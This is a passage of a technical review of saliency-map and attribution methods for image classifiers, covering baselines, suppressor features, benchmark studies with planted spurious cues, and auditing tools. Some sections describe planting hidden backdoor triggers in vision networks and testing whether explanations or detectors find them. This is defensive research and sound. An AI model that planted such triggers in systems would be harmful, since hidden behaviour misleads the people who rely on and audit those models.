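All six numbers are correct. With a baseline of 0.9, the sign also shows that $g$ is falling, because the baseline is close enough to make the comparison local. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes the question explicit.

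A black baseline compares a photograph with a black image, and few users want that comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that the straight path from black to the photograph starts among images unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the network's gradients. A blurred copy of the photograph keeps the path closer to the training data, and a baseline from another class would suit a user who wants to know why the label was "husky" and not "shih-tzu".

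The choice of baseline has a large effect in practice. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 photographs with a ResNet18 network. Its measure, DiffID, is high if adding the top-scoring pixels to an empty image quickly restores the prediction and removing them quickly destroys it. Integrated Gradients scored 0.16 with a black baseline, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy. The paper's proposed variant, which follows a different path, stayed between 0.31 and 0.35. These figures don't show which baseline is correct, because the test also has to fill in the removed pixels, and the fill may suit one baseline better than another.

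A common remedy is to average over many baselines. As *FRInGe* (2026) describes, Expected Gradients draws them from a reference distribution, typically the training data, which makes the maps more stable. But each baseline gives a different comparison, and the average mixes them together. For $g$, the three attributions in the table average 0.31, which is positive even though the output falls if $x$ increases.

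### Models simple enough to explain

The theorems do not rule out attributions that come with some knowledge of the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) worked out how much knowledge is enough. They imagine a user who knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions. The prediction for one input rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the predictions the model could make on a random sample of other inputs.

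Gradients fail this test for the class of all differentiable functions, even if there is a limit on how steep the functions can be. A function can always take on any permitted slope at one point and go back to its former values a hair's breadth away. Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. If it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of $x$, then for a step of size $t$,

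$$\big|f(x+t) - f(x) - t f'(x)\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta t^2$$

For $g$, the slope at 1 is −1 and $\beta$ is 4. A user who knew both numbers could calculate, without running the model again, that raising $x$ by 0.1 lowers the output to between 0.88 and 0.92. This kind of bound doesn't exist for a ReLU network, because its gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off.

The same framework covers some of the evidence from probing. A changed input that gets a different label is informative about rich classes of models only if it is the closest such input to the original, because everything nearer must then keep the original label. Practical search methods can't guarantee that they have found the closest one. Any other changed input shows the label only at that one point, and the model could do almost anything around it. Collecting a finite number of additional explanations doesn't help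 if the user demands certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open what a user could conclude with high probability, which is the kind of conclusion that the 60 random changes allow.

Their proofs are for tabular data, such as loan applications, and they leave images to future work. But they note a parallel in earlier vision research, where networks trained to resist tiny changes to the image often have much more readable gradients than ordinary networks.

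### Correlated features

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that separate scores for each feature can fail for very simple functions if the features are correlated, and that scores for groups of features can succeed where separate ones fail. This matters for images, where neighbouring pixels are nearly identical. The paper also argues that the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues are unsurprising, because nobody expects separate scores to capture a highly non-linear model, but the parabola $g$ and the functions in the paper's own theorems are simple.

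Near-copies also make explanations hard to reproduce. One training run may produce a network that relies mainly on the first of two similar features, and another run an equally accurate network that relies on the second. A faithful ranking must then put the first feature higher for one network and the second higher for the other. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) uses this conflict to prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. The problem also appeared in the electrocardiogram study, where the networks all performed well and differed only in the random numbers that started their training, but the correlation between their attributions averaged just 0.52. The maps may each have been right about their own network, but they disagreed too much to be a reliable guide to how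 a disease shows up in the recording.

### Features that only remove noise

Correlation also lies behind a dispute over whether attributions that are correct about the model can still be wrong. Suppose the label $z$ is either 1 or −1, and a classifier receives two features:

$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $d$ is a disturbance unrelated to the label. In a photograph, $x_1$ might be the brightness of an object, $x_2$ the brightness of the wall behind it, and $d$ the lighting. On its own, $x_2$ is useless for predicting the label. But the model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ perfectly, because it subtracts the disturbance. A feature that helps in this way is called a suppressor.

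With $z = 1$ and $d = 2$, the features are 3 and 2 and the output is 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, and LRP all give attributions of 3 and −2. The closest input on the border between the two labels is $x_1 = x_2 = 2.5$, so a counterfactual explanation would change both features by the same amount.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a more general version, in which the two features contain noise with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear classifier then has weights in the ratio

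$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

If the correlation is 0.9 and the noise in $x_1$ is three times as large as in $x_2$, the suppressor's weight is 2.7 times that of the informative feature. Keeping only the top-ranked features therefore doesn't remove suppressors. Some methods do give the suppressor an attribution of zero. One computes the covariance between each feature and the model's output, which in the simple example is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. These methods use statistics of the training data as well as the model.

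Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. In their example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model will use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees age marked as important may wrongly conclude that the disease depends on it, or distrust a sound model. Likewise, a high score for a protected attribute such as gender may only mean that the model is removing the attribute's influence from another feature. The networks that Clark and colleagues trained with a balanced watermark may have used the watermark this way.

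Under this report's definition of a cause, however, $x_2$ is a cause of the prediction, because changing it from 2 to 0 while $x_1$ stays at 3 raises the output from 1 to 3. An engineer who wants to know what happens if something covers the wall needs an attribution that includes $x_2$, and the covariance method would leave it out. The engineer is asking which features affect the output, which depends on the model, while Haufe and colleagues ask which features carry information about the label, and that depends on the data. An attribution of −2 is therefore a fair answer for the engineer but a misleading one for a doctor looking for signs of disease.

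*cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that some features are informative only in combination. If the label depends on whether two patches have the same colour, and each colour is equally common, neither patch is associated with the label by itself. Testing the association of one feature at a time would therefore miss both patches, although together they determine the label.

Whether changing a suppressor affects the model's output depends on whether $x_1$ changes too. A change in the lighting alters both features: with $d = 0$ instead of 2, they become 1 and 0, and the output is still 1. But if a user edits only the background, for example by repainting the wall, the output does change. Haufe and colleagues write of a similar example that interventions on the suppressor would not even affect the model's output, which is true of the lighting change but not of the repainting.

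## Do saliency maps reveal a false cause that researchers have planted?

The saliency maps of an ordinary network are hard to check because nobody knows what the network relies on. If the map of a chest radiograph marks a rib, the map may be wrong, or the network may use the rib. Researchers can test the maps against a known cause by planting one. They add a cue, such as a hospital tag, to the training images of one class, train a network that depends on the cue, and see whether the maps mark it.

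*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) compares planting a false cause with other ways of grading saliency maps. Blanking out the pixels that a map ranks highest produces images unlike any in the training data. Retraining the network on the blanked images solves that problem, but the retrained network is no longer the one that produced the map. In the paper's own benchmark, the researchers plant a trigger, a pattern that makes the network output a label they chose. Because every test picture exists with and without the trigger, they can swap clean pixels back in, in the order that the map ranks them, without having to make up replacement pixels.

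A planted cue is useful for testing saliency maps only if the network uses it. Researchers who add a cue to the data still have to check that the network relies on it.

Some early tests skipped this check. In one, every dog and every bird appeared on a background that revealed its class, and the test counted a map as correct only if it marked the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on those pictures and found that it could classify accurately from the background alone or from the animal alone, so a map that marked the dog may have been right. They raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), an early benchmark that found some methods more prone to false positives than others.

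### Forcing the network to use the cue

Zhou and colleagues solve the problem by randomly changing labels. They keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the cue to every image whose new label is positive. A two-class network that ignores the cue has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$, the labels are random and the original picture contains no information about them, so a network that gets more than 95 per cent of 200 test images right must be using the cue. The chance of guessing that well is less than one in $10^{40}$.

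Researchers trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species, planting one of five cues in the images: a watermark, or a change in blur, brightness, hue or noise within part of the picture. Seventy of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the region where the cue can appear. The study tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME, which hides segments of the image and estimates how much each contributes. None of the five methods consistently placed nearly all of the attribution inside the region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent there when the region covered 40 per cent of the image, compared with 40 per cent for a random map.

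The maps often did worse on images without the watermark. The network classified these as negative because the watermark was missing, so a correct map would mark the empty place where it could have been. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a method like LIME can easily hide a watermark that is there but can't easily construct one that isn't. The white-square experiment in *Introduction to Computer Vision* had a similar result. The shortcut network's gradient map peaked in the right corner in 96 per cent of pictures with the square, but in only 56 per cent without it.

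SHAP also marked larger watermarks better than smaller ones, although users most need help with cues they would otherwise overlook. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing a real model, developers train one that certainly uses a known feature and check that their chosen method finds it.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In these tests, the evaluator knows where to look. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an explanation could reveal a fault to someone who doesn't. For example, an engineer might receive a network that grades arthritis in knee radiographs without knowing that it relies on a hospital tag.

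The researchers used three tasks: sorting hand radiographs into five age groups, grading knee radiographs from 0 to 4 for arthritis, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, they planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a small text tag ("MGH" on the hand radiographs), a vertical striped pattern or a blurred background.

To confirm that a network relied on signal $c$, which went with class $j$, they took images that had no signal and that the network did not assign to $j$. They added the signal and counted how often the output changed to $j$:

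$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j} = P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

They called a model spurious if this score exceeded 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it stayed below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

The spurious score comes from editing the image, so the study treats the effect of that edit as the truth and grades the maps against it. Anyone who already suspects the tag can make the same edit and learn more from it than from a map. A map's practical value therefore depends mostly on whether it can lead someone to suspect a false cause in the first place.

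Three measures cover different situations. Write $E_{\text{spu}}(x_{\text{norm}})$ for a spurious model's map of an image without the signal, and so on for the other combinations. $S$ is the similarity of two maps, measured by SSIM, and $x_{\text{gt}}$ is an ideal map that marks only the signal:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{known signal} &= S\big(E_{\text{spu}}(x_{\text{spu}}),\; x_{\text{gt}}\big)\\
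\text{cause for concern} &= S\big(E_{\text{spu}}(x_{\text{norm}}),\; E_{\text{norm}}(x_{\text{norm}})\big)\\
\text{false alarm} &= S\big(E_{\text{norm}}(x_{\text{spu}}),\; E_{\text{spu}}(x_{\text{spu}})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

A good method has a high value for the known signal and low values for cause for concern and false alarm. A high cause-for-concern value means that the faulty model's maps look like a sound model's on clean images. A high false-alarm value means that the maps look alike on tagged images whether or not the model uses the tag. Adebayo and colleagues treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Each cell below gives the value for the tag, then the value for the blur.

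| Measure | Images | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Hand | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.20 | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.13 |
| Known signal | Knee | 0.51 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.18 | 0.47 / 0.17 | 0.76 / 0.31 |
| Known signal | Dogs | 0.71 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.30 | 0.79 / 0.31 | 0.88 / 0.35 |
| Cause for concern | Hand | 0.37 / 0.28 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.75 / 0.64 |
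| Cause for concern | Knee | 0.32 / 0.23 | 0.33 / 0.22 | 0.35 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.67 |
| Cause for concern | Dogs | 0.42 / 0.38 | 0.41 / 0.33 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.71 |
| False alarm | Hand | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.47 | 0.68 / 0.51 |
| False alarm | Knee | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.45 / 0.33 | 0.69 / 0.58 |
| False alarm | Dogs | 0.59 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.47 | 0.73 / 0.73 |

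The maps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the picture, and the results for the stripe were similar, but the maps mostly failed to mark the blur. The blur figures deserve some caution because another table in the appendix seems to report the known-signal measure for blurred hand radiographs under a different name, with values from 0.49 to 0.92.

A fourth measure, which compares a normal model's map of a tagged image with the ideal map, makes the tag result less impressive. For the dogs, plain gradients scored 0.76 for normal models and 0.71 for models that relied on the tag. Integrated Gradients scored 0.77 and 0.79, respectively. So the map of a tagged dog picture marked the tag about equally well whether or not the model depended on it, much as Clark and colleagues later found with their watermark. However, the spurious score counts only changes of label, so the tag may still have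 slightly shifted the normal models' outputs.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern values that maps of clean images would not alert the engineer. The values support this conclusion less strongly than the researchers suggest. Only Guided Backpropagation produced similar maps for the two kinds of model. The other three methods scored between 0.22 and 0.42, which means, on the researchers' own scale, that the maps mostly looked different. But this difference wouldn't necessarily warn the engineer of a fault, because two sound networks can also produce different maps, as the electrocardiogram networks did, and the measure doesn't include a comparison between sound networks. The engineer also has only one model, so can't compare its maps with those of another.

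The study also tested TCAV, which measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user chooses. When the user tested for the planted causes, TCAV revealed the tag and the stripe but not the blur. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of spurious and normal models were too similar to tell apart.

### Two hundred people, half of them forewarned

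Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants, chosen at random, received a warning about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images with the most influence on the prediction, or, as a control, only the predictions. The median ratings were as follows.

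| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

None of the explanations led unwarned participants to reject the spurious model. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV group rejected it. Participants who saw SmoothGrad maps gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 even when they knew what kind of fault to look for.

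The explanations did have some effect. Without a warning, the median rating of the spurious model was 4 among people who saw only the predictions and 3 with each of the three explanations, and the paper marks these differences as statistically significant. The influential training images lowered the rating of the normal model just as much, so they seem to have made people warier in general. SmoothGrad and TCAV left the normal model at 4. They may have given people a vague sense that something was wrong with the spurious model, but a median of 3, the midpoint of the scale, would not stop a hospital from installing it.

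### Information that people don't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply that the maps may contain the evidence even if people miss it. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a second classifier to tell the two groups apart, using maps from 70 networks of each kind. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy on maps from the remaining 60 networks, where guessing would score 0.5.

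The networks had to recognise simple shapes, either flat or rendered in three dimensions. The cues were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. With Integrated Gradients maps, the second classifier scored 0.80, 0.83 and 0.72 for these cues on the flat shapes, and at least 0.98 for each on the rendered ones. It also scored above chance on cue-free pictures from classes that never had a cue in training, with 0.59 to 0.69 for flat shapes and 0.98 to 1.00 for rendered shapes. According to Cardozo and colleagues, nothing in such maps of the rendered shapes would obviously alert a person.

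They also criticise the three similarity measures, which they tested on artificial heat maps, some perfect and some pure noise. The perfect maps scored 1.000 for the known signal, 0.991 for cause for concern and 0.990 for false alarms. The noise scored 0.965, 0.996 and 0.996, so anyone reading only these scores could mistake noise for an excellent map of the known signal. The formula for SSIM may explain this. If the variances of both maps are small compared with the constant $C_2$, the factor containing the covariance is close to 1 no matter how little the maps have in common.

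The reply weakens the claim that maps of clean images contain no trace of a shortcut. But it is of little help to the engineer, who would need 140 other networks for the same task, already sorted by whether they relied on the same cue. The classifier was therefore trained with information about the cue that a person looking at the maps didn't have. It also outputs only yes or no, without naming the cue.

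Such a collection of models does exist in some security research. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes automated detectors that look for hidden triggers by analysing attributions. One detector achieved an AUROC of up to 0.99 on networks that screen PDF files for malware. According to the report, the approach may not work on networks that locate or outline objects in images, because triggers there usually don't produce clear anomalies in the attributions.

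Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, needed only normal networks for comparison. They trained 12 on everyday photographs and measured how much the saliency maps for 50 ordinary pictures varied from one network to another. They counted a suspect network as detected if its maps stood out more than those of any normal network. The cause-for-concern measure lacks such a comparison.

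The best method depended on the fault, so someone who doesn't know the fault can't know which method to choose. Four of the suspect networks had trained on pictures with the number of the correct class printed in a corner. Integrated Gradients detected all four, Guided Backpropagation two and Grad-CAM one. Among six networks with a hidden trigger, Guided Backpropagation detected four, Grad-CAM three and Integrated Gradients one. None of the methods detected the three networks trained without a particular class, or the one trained on pictures with blurred faces.

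Denain and Steinhardt also checked whether the maps stood out more on the pictures that triggered the unusual behaviour than on other pictures. The AUROC was between 0.94 and 1.00 for hidden triggers and between 0.42 and 0.85 for printed class numbers, where Grad-CAM stayed close to chance throughout.

### Sixteen methods and an edge detector

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a network that classifies everyday photographs. Four were small pictures pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network output "bullfrog". Four were visual styles applied to the whole image, and four were ordinary objects already in the scene, such as a fork.

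The researchers tested saliency maps only on triggers that were pasted pictures, because these have an exact location. They applied 16 attribution methods to 100 photographs that contained a trigger and calculated the correlation between each map and the trigger's outline. They repeated this for two networks, with an edge detector for comparison. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including plain gradients and LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

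Occlusion may have done well because it comes closest to an experiment. When the grey square covers the trigger, the network's output should return to normal. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion works less well on very small or large features, and the trigger, which covered about 8 per cent of the photograph, may have been a suitable size for it. The correlation is also a strict measure. If the network recognised the smiley by its eyes and mouth, a map that marked only those would be correct but still score poorly.

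An engineer looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have pictures that contain it. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine tools that don't need such pictures. Each tool generates or searches for images that make the network output a given label, because these images may resemble the trigger. These feature-synthesis tools are closer to probing than to saliency maps, since most of them repeatedly change an image in response to the network's output.

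One thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one tool, and the tenth saw images from all nine. Participants chose from eight options for each trigger, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. No single tool led people to the right answer more than half the time. The combination of all nine did best, though not by a statistically significant margin, and none of the tools helped with the visual styles.

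Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis achieves more with less information, because it works without pictures of the trigger. That does make its task harder, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. The study tested feature synthesis by asking people to choose the trigger from a list. It didn't ask anyone to identify a trigger from a saliency map, and instead measured how well the maps matched the trigger's outline.

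### How planted causes differ from natural ones

Networks learn planted triggers unusually strongly, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, so finding one may be much easier than finding a fault that arose by accident. Their pasted pictures changed the network's output to the intended label in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, compared with only 31 to 43 per cent for the everyday objects, which more closely resemble natural shortcuts. Other studies deliberately made the planted effect strong. Adebayo and colleagues kept only models with a spurious score above 0.85, and Zhou and colleagues assigned labels by coin toss, which left the cue as the only useful information in the image.

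A natural shortcut usually competes with real evidence. A network might base its prediction mostly on the lungs, and a little on the hospital tag and the contrast typical of one scanner. Zhou and colleagues approximated this by raising $r$ from 0.5 towards 1, which made the birds themselves informative again. The attribution to the cue could then fall. SHAP's attribution to the watermark clearly fell, but the maps showed no such trend for the other cues.

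*ICON decomposition* (2026) also varies the strength of the cue, but it tests concept methods rather than saliency maps. The researchers inserted a microscope artefact into the training images of ten skin-lesion classifiers, which rely on it to different degrees. Concept activation vectors, the basis of TCAV, flagged artefacts that a network had never learned to use, whereas the paper's own method gave them an importance near zero. This conflicts with Adebayo and colleagues' impression that TCAV is less prone to false alarms.

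Planted causes also tend to be easy to outline, because a test that scores maps by location needs a cue with a known location, such as a tag or a pasted picture. But such cues stand out most to the eye. If maps highlight prominent structures whatever the model does, as Clark and colleagues argue, they will highlight these cues without reflecting the model, and their scores will be too high. The blur was less conspicuous, and in the main results the maps did much worse on it.

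Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, avoid part of this problem by using the size of an effect as the standard instead of an outline. They work with simple drawings of birds whose parts they can remove without leaving a trace. The true importance of a part $S_j$, such as the wings, is the change in the output when that part disappears:

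$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

In tests on black-and-white images, tables and time series, nine widely used explanation methods showed significant limitations. The framework depends on removing features cleanly, which is much easier in a drawing than in a photograph.

Poor results on planted causes are a bad sign for saliency maps, because real faults are probably harder to find. Casper and colleagues are more cautious, saying it isn't clear how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a tool. Good results are less informative, since a map that reveals a bright tag may still miss a slight difference in contrast between two scanners. We also can't use these tests to estimate how many shortcuts maps miss in models already in use, because that would require a complete list of the shortcuts in those models.

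## Do improved or combined saliency maps solve the problem?

The tests so far mostly evaluate saliency maps one at a time. But a gradient map takes only one backward pass through the network, so an auditor can make thousands and look for patterns across images, or compare the maps of different models. The auditor also doesn't have to suspect a particular cause first. These are the main advantages of fixed maps, and several newer tools are designed to exploit them.

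### Sorting thousands of maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, in the same paper as the horse watermark. It sorts maps into groups that look alike, on the assumption that each group reflects a different way of reaching the label. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe how it works. The user computes an LRP map for every image, often shrinks the maps, and calculates the similarity of each pair of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$:

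$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each map is linked only to the maps it most resembles. The eigenvectors of a matrix built from these links reduce each map to a few numbers, which are similar for closely linked maps. A person then looks at the resulting clusters and works out what the images in each have in common. When half the images of the digit 0 were red and all other digits were white, the maps of the zeros fell into two clusters, one for zeros recognised by colour and one for zeros recognised by shape.

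SpRAy doesn't need a list of suspected cues, but Delzer and Bender found it hard to use. They tested it on nine versions of five image collections, most with only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the most unbalanced versions, just 20 of the 1,000 images broke the link between the cue and the label. SpRAy picked these out almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. When the cue was the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only six belonged there. For four of the nine versions, the researchers got no usable grouping. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the group boundaries by hand after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have done the same.

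Some of these failures may be useful to an auditor searching for unknown shortcuts. In one collection of tissue images, SpRAy grouped the pictures by a black bar that covered part of a few of them, instead of by the colour cast the researchers were looking for. The bar happened to occur only in images of healthy tissue. Delzer and Bender treat it as a distraction, but an auditor would want to know about it, and would still have to check whether the network used it.

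SpRAy also tends to group maps by position, so a watermark whose position varies between images may end up in several clusters. Hinns and Martens avoid this by grouping attributions by the name of the image part they fall on. A segmentation model outlines parts such as "eyes" and "mane" in each image, and their Segment Attribution Tables record each part's average attribution and rank across the images.

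They tested the tables on a classifier of horses and zebras, adding a watermark to a random corner of some of the zebra training pictures. The watermark stood out clearly in the tables once about 15 per cent of the zebra pictures had it. Accuracy on test images with and without the watermark stayed similar until the share passed 25 per cent, so the maps revealed the problem earlier than the accuracy figures did. This is one of the better results for fixed maps. However, the researchers had put "watermark" on the list of twelve parts themselves. A cue that nobody thinks to name can appear in the table only if the segmentation model is left to choose the parts and happens to find it.

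### Comparing the maps of three networks

OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, introduced, adds the comparison that a single map lacks. It tests whether a network relies on features linked to a known attribute, such as a patient's sex:

1. Take the network under audit and train two others. One learns the same task from data in which the attribute is balanced across the labels. The other learns to predict the attribute.
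2. Compute a saliency map for each network and each test image, divide the maps into blocks, and average the attribution in each block.
3. Rank the blocks within each image, with 1 as the most important, and take each block's median rank over all images. This gives one profile per network.
4. Use linear regression to remove whatever the balanced network's profile predicts from the other two profiles.
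5. Correlate the remainders, $e_A$ for the audited network and $e_B$ for the attribute network:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_r e_{A,r}\,e_{B,r}}{\sqrt{\sum_r e_{A,r}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_r e_{B,r}^2}}$$

The product $e_{A,r}\,e_{B,r}$ measures how much block $r$ contributes to the correlation, and these products form a new map. Step 4 should mostly remove a conspicuous structure that attracts attribution in all three networks, which partly addresses the objection of Clark and colleagues.

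In the main test, the audited network learned to recognise blond hair from photographs of 5,000 blond people, all but 25 of them women, and 5,000 others, all but 25 of them men. The correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97, depending on the type of network and the blocks. It was between 0.76 and 0.92 for chest radiographs and 0.89 for brain scans, again with sex as the attribute. As the researchers added exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero for the radiographs and below zero for the faces.

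They also used the new map to change the network, weakening its internal features in the blocks linked to sex and strengthening them in the blocks linked to the task. In a ResNet50, this raised accuracy on the least accurately classified combination of hair colour and sex from 21 to 75 per cent. When they moved the map's values to the wrong places, accuracy stayed at 21 per cent on average, which is good evidence that the locations mattered. The method worked much less well on chest radiographs, where the same measure rose from 26 to 30 per cent for one type of network and fell from 35 to 33 per cent for another.

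An invented example with six blocks shows why the new map needs careful reading. The last column gives each block's contribution, scaled so that the absolute values add up to 1.

| Block | Rank in balanced network | Rank in audited network | Rank in sex classifier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 1 | 2 | 4 | −0.02 |
| Forehead | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.15 |
| Eyes | 3 | 4 | 3 | −0.02 |
| Mouth | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.05 |
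| Chin | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Background | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.34 |

The correlation is 0.87. The chin has the highest contribution, as it should, but the background comes second even though all three networks rank it last. A block also scores highly if both networks rank it lower than the regression predicts.

OSCAR requires aligned images, labels for the suspected attribute, and enough data to train a balanced network. With those labels, an auditor could discover the shortcut just by comparing accuracy across groups. OSCAR also indicates where in the image the shortcut lies.

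### Shortcuts that differ between images

A single profile for the whole dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some images. A follow-up paper, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), makes the three-way comparison separately for each image and then groups the results. The method still needs a known attribute and a balanced network. On five image collections, the groups helped to find errors. When the researchers ranked new images by the error rates of the groups each image resembled, the top 20 per cent contained substantially more than 20 per cent of the errors.

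The evidence that the maps find the shortcut itself is weaker. The researchers covered the regions that the group maps linked to the shortcut and measured the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-classified combinations of label and attribute. Covering those regions should narrow the gap if they caused it, but the gap narrowed for three of the ten pairings of dataset and network type and widened for the other seven. Covering the regions linked to the task usually did far more damage, which suggests that the networks relied on those regions.

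Masking may have failed partly because it produces unnatural images. The researchers also tried adjusting the networks' internal features instead, weakening the shortcut regions and strengthening the task regions. This narrowed the average gap in all ten cases, by 0.1 to 12.8 percentage points. But it doesn't isolate the shortcut either, because it changes both kinds of region at once. Achara and colleagues themselves warn against treating a high contribution as ground-truth evidence of a cause.

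### When the cause is missing from the picture

All of these tools trace a prediction to something in the images being classified, but the cause may be something missing from them, as in the watermark tests of Zhou and colleagues. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep pictures. The network learned to treat the square as a sign of a sheep and often labelled sheep without a square as cows. For one of these misclassified sheep, the Grad-CAM map marked mainly the animal and couldn't show the missing square.

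Bacha and George therefore looked for the cause in the training images. They first measured how strongly each training image $z_i$ affected the network's handling of the test image $z_j$. Let $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$ be the direction in which the network's weights $\theta$ would have to move to increase its error on image $z$. The score is the cosine of the angle between the directions for the two images:

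$$S(z_i, z_j) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_i),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_j)\big)$$

If the score is high, another training step on $z_i$ should also reduce the error on $z_j$. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training image gives an influence map, showing which parts of that image the score depends on. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training image was a sheep with a red square, and the influence map highlighted the square.

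The researchers checked the influence maps on small photographs of ten kinds of object. They kept only the top-ranked 20 per cent of a training image's pixels, trained the network on the result for one step, and measured the change in error on the test image. The error fell by 0.08 on average, but it rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20 per cent instead. The difference shrank as they kept more pixels, and at 70 per cent it was no longer statistically significant.

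This method can reveal a kind of cause that ordinary maps can easily miss, but it has limits. The user needs the training images, which the buyer of a finished classifier may not have. An influence map is also a gradient map, so it might mark a red square just because the square is conspicuous. Bacha and George could have checked this with a network trained on images where the square was equally common on sheep and cows, and therefore useless for telling them apart, but they didn't. Once the influence map has suggested that the square matters, pasting one onto the misclassified sheep would test this directly.

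### Several explanations at once

A single map can also mislead by leaving out alternatives, since different small parts of an image may each be enough for the same label. *One Explanation Is Not Enough* (Shitole et al., 2020) proposed Structured Attention Graphs to show several of these parts together. The top of each graph shows small sets of image patches, each enough to keep the classifier's confidence close to its value for the full image. The branches below show how the confidence changes as patches are removed one at a time.

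In their user study, people compared altered versions of an image and judged how the classifier would respond to them. Those who used the graphs answered more accurately than those who used ordinary saliency maps. This is a better test than asking whether people like an explanation, because the classifier's output shows which answer is right. But the graph gives people the results of many occlusions, so its success is partly evidence that experimenting on the image helps. Like occlusion, the graph can't separate the effect of a patch's colour from that of its shape.

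### Training networks to have cleaner maps

Another approach leaves the saliency method alone and changes the network. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, start from a network with a single layer, $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$. If $\phi(x)$ is its gradient map and $x'$ is a slightly altered image, then

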